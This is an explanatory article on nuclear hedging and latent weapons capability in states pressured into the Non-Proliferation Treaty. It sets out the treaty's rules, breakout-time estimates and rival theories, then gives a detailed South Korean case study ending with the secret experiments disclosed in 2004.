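# Nuclear hedging and latent capability after coerced treaty adherence

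## What nuclear hedging and latent capability are

Since the 1960s several states have stopped work on nuclear weapons, or joined the treaty that forbids them, because a stronger state threatened them with a serious loss, such as the end of military protection or reactor fuel supplies. Some of them kept plants, laboratories and trained staff that could restart the work. Latent capability, or latency, means those plants, materials and skills, whatever the state intends to do with them. Nuclear hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the ability to build weapons fairly quickly without deciding to build them. Whether pressure ends a state's weapons option or only suspends it depends on how much of the capability survives and whether the government keeps it to preserve that option. Proposals to limit advanced AI by treaty raise the same question about chips, algorithms and skilled people.

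In the 1960s forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, but today there are nine. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite attributed the difference mainly to the United States, which had created a political climate in which would-be nuclear powers gave up their programmes or held them back. He also warned that some of these states might resume weapons work. Outside observers can find it hard, for years at a time, to tell whether a state has paused its programme or ended it.

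### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and permits

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises in Article II not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, does not define "manufacture" or mention enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that yield material for a bomb.

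Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a state keeps its other promises. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state may therefore own a complete fuel cycle, from uranium mine to reprocessing plant, provided it puts the material under safeguards and makes no weapon. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) describes this as a legal route to the technology that leaves room for hedging later. It adds that the right to enrich uranium has long been vague, though some observers think the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran settled the question.

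Article X lets a party withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are. The article does not require it to dismantle or hand back what it built as a member. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (2020) recounts that North Korea joined in 1985, worked towards weapons before and after joining, left, and tested a device in 2006. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 but did not change the withdrawal clause.

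Safeguards help limit what a state can do with the nuclear material it is allowed to own. For a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, they apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities on its territory, including material it has failed to declare. Inspectors used to concentrate on declared sites. After they found undeclared material and activities in some states in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives it more information and wider access. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible and that the system works by deterring states through the risk of early detection. A state may also lawfully take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, under an arrangement with the IAEA.

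The Agency also studies the technical paths by which each state could acquire weapon material. According to the glossary, it does this without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. Inspectors can verify that plutonium is where the state said it would be, but this does not establish why the state wanted it.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and the slowest step

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons, and the same kind of plant can do both. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing about 825 of the other atoms raises the share to 4 per cent, enough for reactor fuel, and removing only about 170 more raises it to 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but ordinary reactor fuel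 has still undergone most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon.

A reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium as it runs. The plutonium stays in the highly radioactive used fuel until a chemical plant separates it, a process called reprocessing. The separated plutonium can be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

Obtaining enough of either material is often the hardest technical challenge for a would-be nuclear power, according to *Seeking the Bomb* (Narang 2022), a study of the 29 states that have pursued nuclear weapons or an option on them. The *Danger Zone* article makes the same point, noting that 26 states tried to develop weapons, or explored the possibility, and never got them, even though basic design information has long been in the open literature. Some decided against it, and others could not marshal the resources. Governments worry so much about enrichment and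 reprocessing plants in countries that have promised never to build a bomb because the plant is the part of a weapons effort that takes years.

### A worked example of breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break a limit, to get a prohibited weapon or the material for one. Estimates usually start from the significant quantity, the IAEA's approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one weapon cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for processing losses, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in a device.

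Hiroshima for Peace records Japanese plans to use 0.7 tonnes of plutonium, a small part of what the country owns, at the Takahama power station. That is just over 87 significant quantities, at 8 kg each.

The IAEA also publishes estimates of how long it would take to turn material into the finished metal parts of a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
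| Pure compounds, or unused fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

Fuel for a power station like Takahama mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that converting such mixtures into weapon components takes one to three weeks, tending towards the longer end. On paper, a state could therefore convert the fuel in about three weeks, well within the three months' notice of withdrawal that Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

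That figure leaves out most of what a government would have to do. The IAEA's estimate assumes that every conversion and manufacturing plant already exists, that the operators have tested their processes, and that someone has designed, built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. A state that has only hedged may have done none of this. The estimate also excludes moving the material, assembling the device, and providing a missile or aircraft to deliver it. It does not account for the risk that inspectors would notice missing fuel, or that other states would respond with sanctions or an attack before the work was finished. It also leaves out the months or years in which ministers, officers and scientists argue about whether to start. Claims that a country is "weeks from a bomb" often confuse the minimum time needed to prepare the material, which is three weeks, with the time needed to produce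 a weapon, which three weeks predicts poorly.

### Latency is a fact about capability, hedging a claim about intent

Scholars define latency differently. Whitlark and Mehta define it technically, as an operational enrichment or reprocessing capability, which 32 states have had at some point. Pilat (2014), in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a workshop report by a specialist at the Los Alamos laboratory, includes expertise and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. The narrower definition makes it easier to count latent states, but the count can mislead. The *Danger Zone* article objects that one widely used dataset credits a state with latency for a single small experimental plant, and so includes Iraq and Libya, neither of which managed to build a bomb. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in Shaw (2022), *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear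 Strategy*, thought any general measure of latency "likely to be a chimera".

The broad version is more useful for states under pressure, because a stronger power can have a plant cancelled or a reactor shut, but it is much harder to take away what the engineers learned.

Hedging adds a purpose to latent capability. Levite defined it as "a national strategy lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback". A state can reach that middle ground by building up its capability and stopping short of a weapon, or by retreating from a weapons programme without completing the rollback. Coerced states would mostly get there by retreating. Narang, for example, describes the 2015 deal as having pushed Iran back from a hidden weapons effort to a form of hedging. He counts this as a success, although the pressure that moved Iran further from a bomb left it the option of building one.

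Narang, too, insists that hedging is a political choice and more than a technical condition. He separates three kinds by what drives them:

- *Technical hedging* occurs where a state faces no acute threat. Civil nuclear work creates an option, and only fringe groups want to use it. His formula is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never".
- *Insurance hedging* occurs where a state does face an acute threat but has a formal guarantee from a great power. It shortens the time to a bomb in case the guarantee fails, and lets its patron, the stronger ally that protects it, know as much. Japan is his main example.
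- *Hard hedging* occurs where a state faces such a threat without a guarantee, and its leaders cannot agree on building weapons. It may have theoretical weapon studies, the capability to make weapon-grade material and even an organisation to manage an arsenal, and it still holds back. India was in this position for years before it armed itself; Sweden was too, and gave the option up.

Narang concedes that technical hedging is the variety of hedging closest to pure latency, because no central authority intends to go further. If hedging has to be a deliberate policy, much technical hedging does not qualify, and Brazil, one of his two standard examples, becomes a borderline case. His scheme also excludes Taiwan and Iraq from hedging during the years of their secret programmes. He calls them "hiders", states that had decided to build weapons and were concealing the attempt. That label applies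 only to the earlier period, so it does not establish whether either state went on to hedge after outsiders stopped its programme.

### What would show intent

The best evidence of hedging is an internal document, such as a cabinet minute, budget line or order, that ties a plant to a future weapons option. Such documents still need careful reading, because a ministry may commission a study of nuclear weapons to end the debate about them, and one official's memorandum does not establish government policy. Levite (2019) argued that sound research on nuclear reversal requires good primary records, and urged researchers to consider other explanations for the activity they observe.

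Plants without an economic reason are weaker evidence, though analysts rely on them heavily. In a statistical comparison across countries, Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards latency, and that energy needs generally do not. This general pattern may not explain why a particular plant exists. A loss-making plant may exist because the state fears a fuel embargo or wants prestige, or because a utility is unwilling to write off the investment.

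Concealment is stronger evidence because lawful work rarely requires it. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, borrowing material from another site during an inspection, and obstructing inspectors. But a laboratory may hide an experiment from its own government, or a company may protect a commercial design, so it matters who concealed the work and who knew about it.

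Military involvement is the last test, and how much it counts depends on what the military is doing. There are few innocent explanations for designing a missile around a nuclear warhead or organising a staff to control one, but a navy can lawfully seek a reactor to power submarines.

Public statements are poor evidence of which strategy a state is pursuing, because an insurance hedger gains by sounding readier than it is and a hider gains by denying everything. Narang accepts that outsiders can seldom tell the strategies apart at the time, since the work that would distinguish them is secret. Conclusions therefore tend to be firmest for programmes whose archives have opened, and judgements about present-day governments have to be more tentative.

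### Three kinds of pressure

"Coerced adherence" means joining a treaty, or obeying it, mainly because a stronger state threatened it with a serious loss. Joining and obeying sometimes happen decades apart, and a defeated state may have no choice about either.

South Korea is the clearest case of pressure to join the NPT. It signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1975, while the United States was working to stop South Korea's weapons programme, and American pressure continued after ratification. Brazil, which stayed outside the treaty until 1998, fits less well. Foreign suppliers had restricted its access to nuclear technology for years, but this pressure was more diffuse, and changes in domestic politics had much to do with its decision to join.

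The United States pressured Taiwan to comply with the treaty rather than to join it. Taiwan had already ratified it in 1970, before the confrontations with Washington that halted its secret nuclear work in 1976 and again in 1988.

Iraq was also a member of the treaty, from 1969, but ran a secret weapons programme anyway. Disarmament imposed after the Gulf War of 1991 ended the programme, with international inspectors entitled to find and destroy what they could. Iraq had far less say over its equipment than a state that bargains under pressure, which can try to keep particular plants. Its scientists' knowledge was the hardest thing for inspectors to remove.

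Japan, which signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976, is the doubtful case of coerced adherence. Historians dispute how hard anyone pressed it to join, and in Narang's account, as Shaw summarises it, Japan often puts pressure on the United States instead. Japanese leaders hint at a nuclear option when regional security worsens, and Washington responds by reaffirming its protection.

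## Why a state that yields to pressure might keep the means to start again

A threat from a stronger power makes nuclear weapons riskier to pursue, but it does not remove the hostile neighbour or the doubts about an ally that made a government want them. A government that gives way may therefore still have a reason to keep the means to restart its programme.

Suppose a government faces a serious danger, does not fully trust its patron to protect it, and starts work on a nuclear weapon. The patron finds out and threatens to withdraw its troops. The government now stands to lose more from the weapon than it would gain, so it stops. But the danger remains, and the ability to build a weapon later is useful insurance. If the threat applies only to weapons, the government does best by keeping as much capability as it can without causing the patron to withdraw. This can be a lot of capability, since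 the NPT lets its members enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under safeguards.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice shifts. Leaders value a weapon at 100, and a fuel cycle that would let them build one later at 40. The weapons programme costs 20 and the fuel cycle alone costs 10. The patron's punishment for building a weapon reduces the state's payoff by 150. In the last column, the patron also punishes the fuel cycle, which reduces the payoff by 50.

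| What the state builds | No threat | Threat against weapons only | Threat against weapons and fuel cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 80 | −70 | −70 |
| Fuel cycle without a weapon | 30 | 30 | −20 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the state faces no threat, it builds the weapon. If the threat applies only to weapons, it pursues the fuel cycle instead. It gives up both only when the threat covers both.

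This result depends on the danger lasting. If peace with the neighbour cut the two values to 10 and 4, neither project would repay its cost, and the state would drop both without being threatened. A guarantee that leaders trusted would have much the same effect, because they would expect never to need a weapon. Leaders may still keep a plant that already exists, even for benefits that would never have justified building it, because the construction cost is spent.

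The argument can also fail if the state keeps building the weapon in secret. If the chance of discovery is only one in five, the expected punishment falls from 150 to 30, and the weapon is worth a net 50 to the state, compared with 30 for the fuel cycle. With these numbers, hedging is the better choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

Leaders must also expect the patron to carry out its threat. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) points out that the United States has accommodated nuclear-armed democracies before, in Israel and India, which leaves its response to a South Korean bomb uncertain. But Kelly (2025), in *Original Version of My Foreign Affairs Essay on South Korean Nuclearization*, thinks American opposition is probably the main reason South Korea is still in the NPT, although interest in nuclear weapons there has not faded. Kelly also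 thinks Washington exaggerates the harm a South Korean bomb would do, but his account fits the argument that a threat can keep a state in the treaty without removing its motive to build a bomb.

### Why a guarantee leaves the motive in place

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argued that a guarantee from a nuclear power is often not enough to replace a national bomb, contrary to what scholars of alliances had long held. An ally in a dangerous region can never be sure what its patron intends now or what a later government will do, so it wants both the guarantee and a weapon. By his count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Exploring is a low bar, and the other 15 did not meet it. But the 12 included countries that hosted large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons, where reassurance should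 have worked best.

Gerzhoy proposes that the patron threaten to abandon the ally if it continues its nuclear program, and promise continued or greater protection if it stops. The threat works when the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces. His case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969, though other scholars attribute more of its restraint to domestic politics.

Gerzhoy argues that a threat of abandonment can stop a weapons programme that fear of abandonment started, but only if the threat is conditional. The ally must believe that its patron will stay if the ally complies and leave if it does not. Otherwise, the threat might speed the programme up. Yet Gerzhoy's premise is that no ally can be certain of its patron's future conduct, so the ally can doubt the new promise as it doubted the old one. It should therefore still have some reason to keep the option of restarting the programme,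 even when coercion succeeds.

In *Article Review 50*, a largely favourable review of Gerzhoy's article, Miller (2016) found it unclear how much assurance is enough. Troops and consultation on strategy seemed to be enough at first, but West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after Washington dropped a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force. If a patron does not know how much assurance its ally needs, it cannot easily tell whether it has removed the motive to hedge.

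Miller also asked why allies do not foresee the coercion and avoid seeking weapons in the first place. They might be gambling on secrecy or hoping to trade the programme for something. In the West German case, he suggested, the United States had not yet earned its reputation for enforcing non-proliferation, which dates only from the 1970s. If he is right, later governments could foresee the pressure and stop short of a weapon before anyone threatened them. Archives would then show a state building civil plants and no confrontation, even though fear of American pressure had shaped the programme from the start.

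*The only choice is both choices* (Korda, 2018) applies similar reasoning directly to hedging, using West Germany and South Korea as cases. It concludes that a patron that relies only on guarantees, or only on threats, is likely to encourage an ally to develop nuclear capabilities secretly while remaining under its protection. Using both rewards the ally for stopping and punishes it for continuing, whereas a guarantee alone carries no penalty for secret work and a threat alone leaves the ally as insecure as before.

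Two American allies are limited evidence for a general rule, and the hedging Korda describes is clandestine. A patron might follow his advice and end the secret work, but still leave a lawful reprocessing plant running openly. The combination also has to last, and Korda warned that American credibility and allied dependence were both eroding. A treaty alone will not provide the reassurance. In his review of Narang's book, Tobias Switzer objected that a signed pact matters less than whether the protected state believes its protector will honour it.

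### Latent capability as a bargaining chip

A government may also keep nuclear plants because it can use them to bargain. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a doctoral dissertation, argues that some states spend years able to make bomb material without making bombs, despite the risk of sanctions or attack, because they can use the capability to extract concessions. Such a state threatens to build weapons if the other side refuses its demand and promises restraint if it agrees. Pakistan asked Washington for more military aid in return for restraining its programme, and Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in exchange for relief from sanctions. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) notes that the CIA had seen several American allies doing this by 1975 and expected more states to "exploit their threshold positions".

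Pressure can create bargains over a state's nuclear capability as well as result from them. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) quotes a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators, who described his country's strategy as "turning threats into opportunities". A government in that position has a reason to give up its capability piece by piece, because it has nothing left to bargain with once it has surrendered everything.

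Volpe finds that a state is in the best bargaining position when it first becomes able to produce bomb material. A state with no working enrichment or reprocessing plant cannot make a convincing threat, and a stronger power can stop it fairly easily by pressuring its suppliers or bombing a reactor, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Once a state can produce bomb material, further capability strengthens its threat but makes its promise of restraint harder to believe.

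A state whose small plant would need two years to make enough material for one bomb can offer to freeze the plant and admit inspectors. If it cheats, the other side has most of two years to notice and respond, so the offer is reassuring even though the state gives up little. If the state already holds enough plutonium for several bombs and could finish one in two months, a freeze leaves the other side only those two months. To make a credible promise, the state would have to ship the plutonium abroad, dismantle plants and accept far more intrusive inspections. The small plant was already alarming enough to start negotiations, so the extra capability adds less to the threat than to what the state must give up to be believed. As its capability grows, the state would eventually have to give up more than any concession is worth.

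A deal also becomes harder to make domestically as a programme ages. An older programme has scientists who want to keep their budgets, politicians who gain from running it and officers waiting for a weapon, so a leader who is willing to trade it away may no longer be able to.

Volpe sorts past episodes by how severe the threat was and how strong the promise was. A moderate threat with a strong promise tends to win concessions, as North Korea did in 1994 when it agreed to give up plutonium production for energy aid. If the threat is moderate but the promise is weak, the talks stall. A severe threat with a weak promise brings punishment, and he cites the 2006 sanctions on North Korea as an example. A severe threat can still succeed if the promise is strong, but the state must make deep cuts first, as he thinks Iran did in 2013.

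Volpe classes North Korea's 1994 promise as strong, yet Shaw points out that North Korea pursued a uranium route to the bomb while the agreement was in force. If analysts call a promise strong because the other side accepted it, the theory comes close to being circular. The bargaining account is also narrow. Volpe excludes Iraq, because Saddam Hussein wanted the weapon and did not use the technology as a bargaining chip, and Brazil, because its governments made no threats linked to their nuclear work. He grants that states rarely build such plants simply to have something to negotiate with.

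Bargaining and insurance require different kinds of plant. Volpe suggests that a state can make its promise believable by leaving its plants above ground, where an attacker could destroy them, or by relying on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. A state that fears abandonment would want a plant that could survive an attack and keep running without foreign suppliers.

### Other reasons to own the same plants

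A country with little fuel of its own may enrich uranium or recycle plutonium so that no foreign supplier can shut down its reactors. Whitlark and Mehta's statistics are evidence against this as a general explanation, but individual cases are hard to judge when the state has been under pressure. If a patron threatens to withhold reactor fuel, its ally has a sound commercial reason to make its own, so an expansion of enrichment or reprocessing soon after a confrontation could reflect fear of an embargo as easily as a wish to keep a weapons option.

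A state might build the same enrichment plant for industrial reasons as it would for nuclear hedging. A ministry may want a domestic centrifuge industry for its engineering skills, exports or jobs, and keep subsidising it even when cheaper fuel is available abroad. Governments subsidise aircraft and steel production for similar reasons.

Then there is bureaucratic momentum. Volpe gives several reasons why nuclear programmes become hard to reverse:

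- The initial cost is very high, and because the technology dates slowly, further spending keeps looking worthwhile.
- Staff get better with practice, so each step makes the next one easier.
- Plants depend on one another. Centrifuges need a conversion plant to supply uranium as a gas, and once a state has built both it has more reason to use both.
- People plan their careers and investments around the programme's expected future, which helps to bring that future about.

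Volpe uses this mainly to explain why leaders find a mature programme hard to trade away. It could equally explain why a plant survives a coerced halt even when nobody in the cabinet has decided to keep the option of restarting. The state would then have latent capability without hedging, although the surviving plant would make hedging easier for a later government that wanted to do it.

A state often has several of these motives at once. Switzer, summarising Narang, says that West Germany and Japan built up their civil nuclear industries partly as a hedge against abandonment, so other motives may also have played a part. It helps to ask whether a plant's civil purpose alone would have kept it open.

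### What each account predicts

The accounts imply different patterns of behaviour after a state gives way:

| Account | Timing | Secrecy | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging after coercion | Weapons work stops; fuel-cycle work continues, and speeds up when the danger or doubts about the patron grow | Civil plants in the open, any weapon studies hidden | The means to make bomb material, and the staff who know how |
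| Gerzhoy | Weapons work fades after threats and assurances together, and may revive if the assurances weaken | Hidden until the patron finds it | Little, if the state depends heavily on its patron's forces |
| Korda | Hedging follows when the patron uses only threats or only guarantees | Hidden from the patron | Secret nuclear work short of a weapon |
| Volpe | Activity rises around negotiations and slows after concessions | Visible to the other side, though perhaps not to the public | A modest working plant that the state can afford to limit |
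| Energy security | Expansion follows reactor building and fears about fuel supply | Open | Plants sized to make reactor fuel |
| Industrial policy | Spending follows budgets, orders and exports | Commercial secrets only | Technology that has buyers |
| Bureaucratic momentum | Work continues at much the same pace whatever the danger | Little change from before | The plants and skills that already exist |

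Secrecy is more useful than plant size for telling these accounts apart. Hidden plutonium work fits Korda's account, but it makes little sense as a bargaining move if the other side does not know about it, and an electricity company would have no obvious need for it. An open commercial plant fits nearly every row, so it is weak evidence when comparing coerced states with those that gave up weapons voluntarily.

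A state's response to a good offer from its patron is another test of why it kept the plant. A state that kept it as a bargaining chip should accept limits if the offer is good enough. One that wants insurance should refuse while the danger lasts, or accept only limits it could quickly undo. If the plant has survived through institutional momentum, leaders may agree to close it and then find that their own nuclear establishment keeps delaying the closure.

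## South Korea: the weapons programme stopped in the 1970s and the experiments disclosed in 2004

In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea. The withdrawal, carried out in 1971, cut US forces there from about 61,000 troops to about 40,000. President Park Chung-hee had not expected it. North Korean commandos had tried to kill him in January 1968, and he had sent about 50,000 soldiers to Vietnam partly because he believed American troops would then stay in Korea. By August 1970 he had founded two defence agencies, which later studied whether South Korea could build nuclear weapons.

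Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, treats the withdrawal of American troops as the main cause of the programme. The number of American troops in South Korea fell by a third while the number of American nuclear weapons there stayed steady, so Park was not reacting to a smaller nuclear arsenal. Hayes, Moon and Bruce (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, put more weight on President Nixon's approach to China in 1971 without consulting Seoul. In both accounts, Park feared that the United States would abandon him.

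The weapons work began in 1972, when one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, started on a bomb design at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), a military research body. In December 1974 Park authorised a larger effort, Project 890, with separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. About fifty people worked on the nuclear warhead and more than 250 on the missile. In a June 1978 review of the programme, which Hayes and colleagues examine closely, CIA analysts found that squabbling and incompetence had held the warhead team back and that it had apparently made little progress.

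Park's aim is less clear. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American documents, includes a November 1974 report that Park had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. CIA analysts thought he had decided only to acquire the ability to build them, as a "precautionary measure". If they were right, South Korea was hedging before anyone put pressure on it. Korean records may never settle the question. Burr doubts that papers on Park's decision survive, and the CIA found that his officials had never written a study of the arguments for and against nuclear weapons.

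### What South Korea tried to buy

To obtain plutonium, the programme needed a suitable reactor and a reprocessing plant. South Korea signed contracts with the French company Saint-Gobain Technique Nouvelle for the reprocessing plant and with a Belgian company for a plant to make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel. It also wanted CANDU power reactors and an NRX research reactor from Canada. CANDU reactors run on natural uranium, so they would have reduced South Korea's dependence on enriched fuel from the United States. India had used plutonium from an NRX-type reactor in its nuclear test of May 1974.

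South Korean officials described the French plant as a training laboratory, too small for weapons. American officials replied that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, which is two and a half significant quantities. South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, conceded that this point was "devastating".

South Korea also offered to put the plant under IAEA safeguards and open it to American inspectors. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, answered that the effectiveness of safeguards was not the main worry. The United States did not want a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, so it was objecting to latent capability, which the NPT permits.

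### Canada's ultimatum and the NPT

On 20 January 1975 Canada told South Korea that it would reconsider the reactor sale unless South Korea ratified the NPT. Three days later South Korean ministers advised Park to accept. He approved the decision on 7 March, and the National Assembly ratified the treaty on 19 March.

Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, reconstructed this sequence from Korean and Canadian archives and concluded that Canadian pressure was decisive. Other scholars had credited a resolution in the US Congress that called on the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, to defer a loan for a second South Korean power reactor. But the resolution reached a Senate committee only on 7 March, the day Park gave his approval. American diplomats urged South Korea to ratify, but the State Department confirmed in January that it had not made ratification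 a condition of any dealings with Seoul. American documents also support Jang's conclusion, as they record a Canadian diplomat telling the US embassy that Park had decided "largely because of Canadian pressure".

South Korea therefore joined the treaty under pressure from Canada, a reactor supplier, and not from its patron. The coercion was mild, since Canada threatened to withhold a sale. South Korea ratified partly to obtain heavy-water reactors that suited a plutonium programme, and Project 890 continued for 21 months after ratification.

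### What the United States threatened

The United States directed its pressure at the French reprocessing plant, and the pressure became serious only in the summer of 1975, after South Korea had ratified the NPT. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the contract. The acting foreign minister refused on 8 September and again later in the autumn. He and his colleagues complained that Japan, which had not yet joined the NPT, was buying a much larger plant from France. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

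Historians disagree about how far the threats went, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

| Threat | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of American loans for the Kori 2 power reactor, and of future support for nuclear energy | Summer and autumn 1975 | American diplomatic cables |
| Damage to the partnership in "broad political and security areas" | During the dispute over the French plant | Sneider's own report of what he said |
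| An end to all economic aid, and removal of American nuclear weapons from Korea | During the same dispute | A British ambassador's undated note of a talk with Sneider |
| An end to support for the nuclear power programme, delivered by the US military | Early 1976 | A Pentagon study |
| A review of the whole relationship, by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld | May 1976 | An interview with a Korean source, published in 1995 |

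Lanoszka found no document in which an American official unambiguously threatened to end the alliance. He doubts that South Korea would have believed such a threat, because ending the alliance would have endangered the whole region. His argument is a little weaker because some records are missing. When Burr published his collection, the U.S. government was still withholding part of what Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Park had said about nuclear matters in August 1975, along with other key records. The threat to reactor finance, by contrast, is well documented. Losing that finance would have hurt South Korea, which imported more than half of its energy by the early 1970s, up from less than a tenth in 1960.

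The American threat was stronger because other suppliers were unwilling to step in. France did not object to cancellation as long as South Korea compensated the company, and a French official remarked that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". Canada withheld its power reactors while the French deal remained in place. South Korea gave up the contract in January 1976.

Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that Park's government had been willing to stop for some time but was holding out for better terms, and that it worked with officials at the French atomic energy commission to get as much as it could from Washington. One piece of evidence is Park's June 1975 interview with the *Washington Post*, in which he said South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. A leader who only wanted to finish a secret programme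 would have had little reason to tell an American newspaper this.

Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976. By then he had received both threats and reassurance, the combination Korda recommends. President Ford had promised him in 1974 that American troops would stay. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarised zone, the United States sent warships to the North Korean coast and flew B-52 bombers towards it every day. Hayes and colleagues consider these displays of commitment the main reason Park backed down. The CIA also pointed to the lack of any immediate need for a bomb and to the poor performance of the ADD, which meant that Park was giving up a programme that had produced little.

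### Work that continued after 1976

In July 1975 two National Security Council staff members warned Secretary of State Kissinger that South Korea's "basic incentives" to develop nuclear weapons would remain even if the United States stopped the French deal. Jimmy Carter, elected president in November 1976, soon strengthened those incentives by planning to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. According to a historian Lanoszka cites, Park told his senior economic adviser that November to develop the nuclear industry on a full scale "without making much noise". His government opened a new institute for nuclear fuel research in December.

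The CIA's study of June 1978 is the best evidence of what followed. The agency found no sign of weapons design, enrichment, reprocessing or a stockpile of bomb material. But the ADD had moved its bomb designers to conventional high explosives, where they used skills that a revived nuclear programme would need, and it had restarted missile development in September 1977. The agency reported that nuclear researchers thought they should do certain work "to keep Seoul's nuclear option open". Some leaders did not support this work, but the government tolerated it because it preserved the option without committing the government to building a bomb.

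This comes close to nuclear hedging, although tolerating researchers' projects is a weaker policy than ordering them. The researchers had won approval for little of what they wanted to do. The evidence comes from a foreign intelligence agency, and no Korean order confirming it has been found. South Korean politicians were meanwhile talking openly about nuclear weapons, which the CIA believed was partly an attempt to make Carter reconsider.

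The United States had also left the researchers little to work on. In 1975, South Korea accepted that Washington could veto the reprocessing of used fuel from American-supplied reactors, a restriction Seoul was still trying to loosen in 2025 and 2026. In 1977, at American insistence, South Korea limited the new institute to testing used fuel rods and barred it from reprocessing them. South Korea kept trained people and useful skills, but it had no plant that could produce bomb material.

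Carter abandoned his withdrawal plan in 1979, and that October the head of South Korea's intelligence service assassinated Park. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in a coup, badly needed American recognition. In 1981 he shrank the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), the main civilian nuclear laboratory, and scrapped what remained of Park's nuclear weapons and missile programmes. Hayes and colleagues think Chun also felt less need for them because President Reagan was more firmly committed to the alliance than Carter.

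### How much American pressure achieved

Burr calls the American effort successful, and other scholars build larger theories on it. Miller argues that the United States deterred later proliferators by showing in South Korea and Taiwan that it would punish them. Gerzhoy credits threats of abandonment. The political scientist Etel Solingen thinks Park gave way to protect an economy that depended on exports and foreign capital.

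Lanoszka accepts that American pressure did much to stop the programme, but he thinks others overstate its importance. South Korea was an easy target because its programme was young and depended on foreign equipment. He attributes the result mainly to American control over finance and nuclear technology, and argues that threats to leave an ally can deepen the fear that made it want a bomb. Carter, for example, wanted to warn Park that building nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, when he was already preparing to bring American troops home. Lanoszka also doubts Miller's wider claim, because the United States acted quietly and other governments may not have learned much from the episode.

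The documents fit his emphasis on economic pressure, since the American threats with the strongest evidence concerned loans and reactors. Solingen's argument about exports is harder to support because, as Lanoszka points out, a leader who cared most about economic growth would have had little reason to start a nuclear weapons programme.

Lanoszka also argues that the success did not last, because South Korea kept violating its safeguards agreement into the 1980s. This objection depends on whether the experiments behind those violations continued Park's programme. The government did not admit to the experiments until 2004.

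### The experiments disclosed in 2004

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), a report by its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, dated 11 November 2004, sets out the main activities:

| Activity | Date | Material used | Result | Who authorised it, according to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide | A very small quantity at 0.72% uranium-235; the aim was 3% | Not stated |
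| Plutonium separation | Fuel irradiated July–December 1981; separation April–May 1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel; probably under 40 mg in the final solution | Scientists, without the government's knowledge |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | Natural uranium compounds | About 154 kg of metal | Scientists, without the government's knowledge |
| Laser enrichment | January, February and May 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg, at 10.2% on average and up to 77% | The president of KAERI alone |

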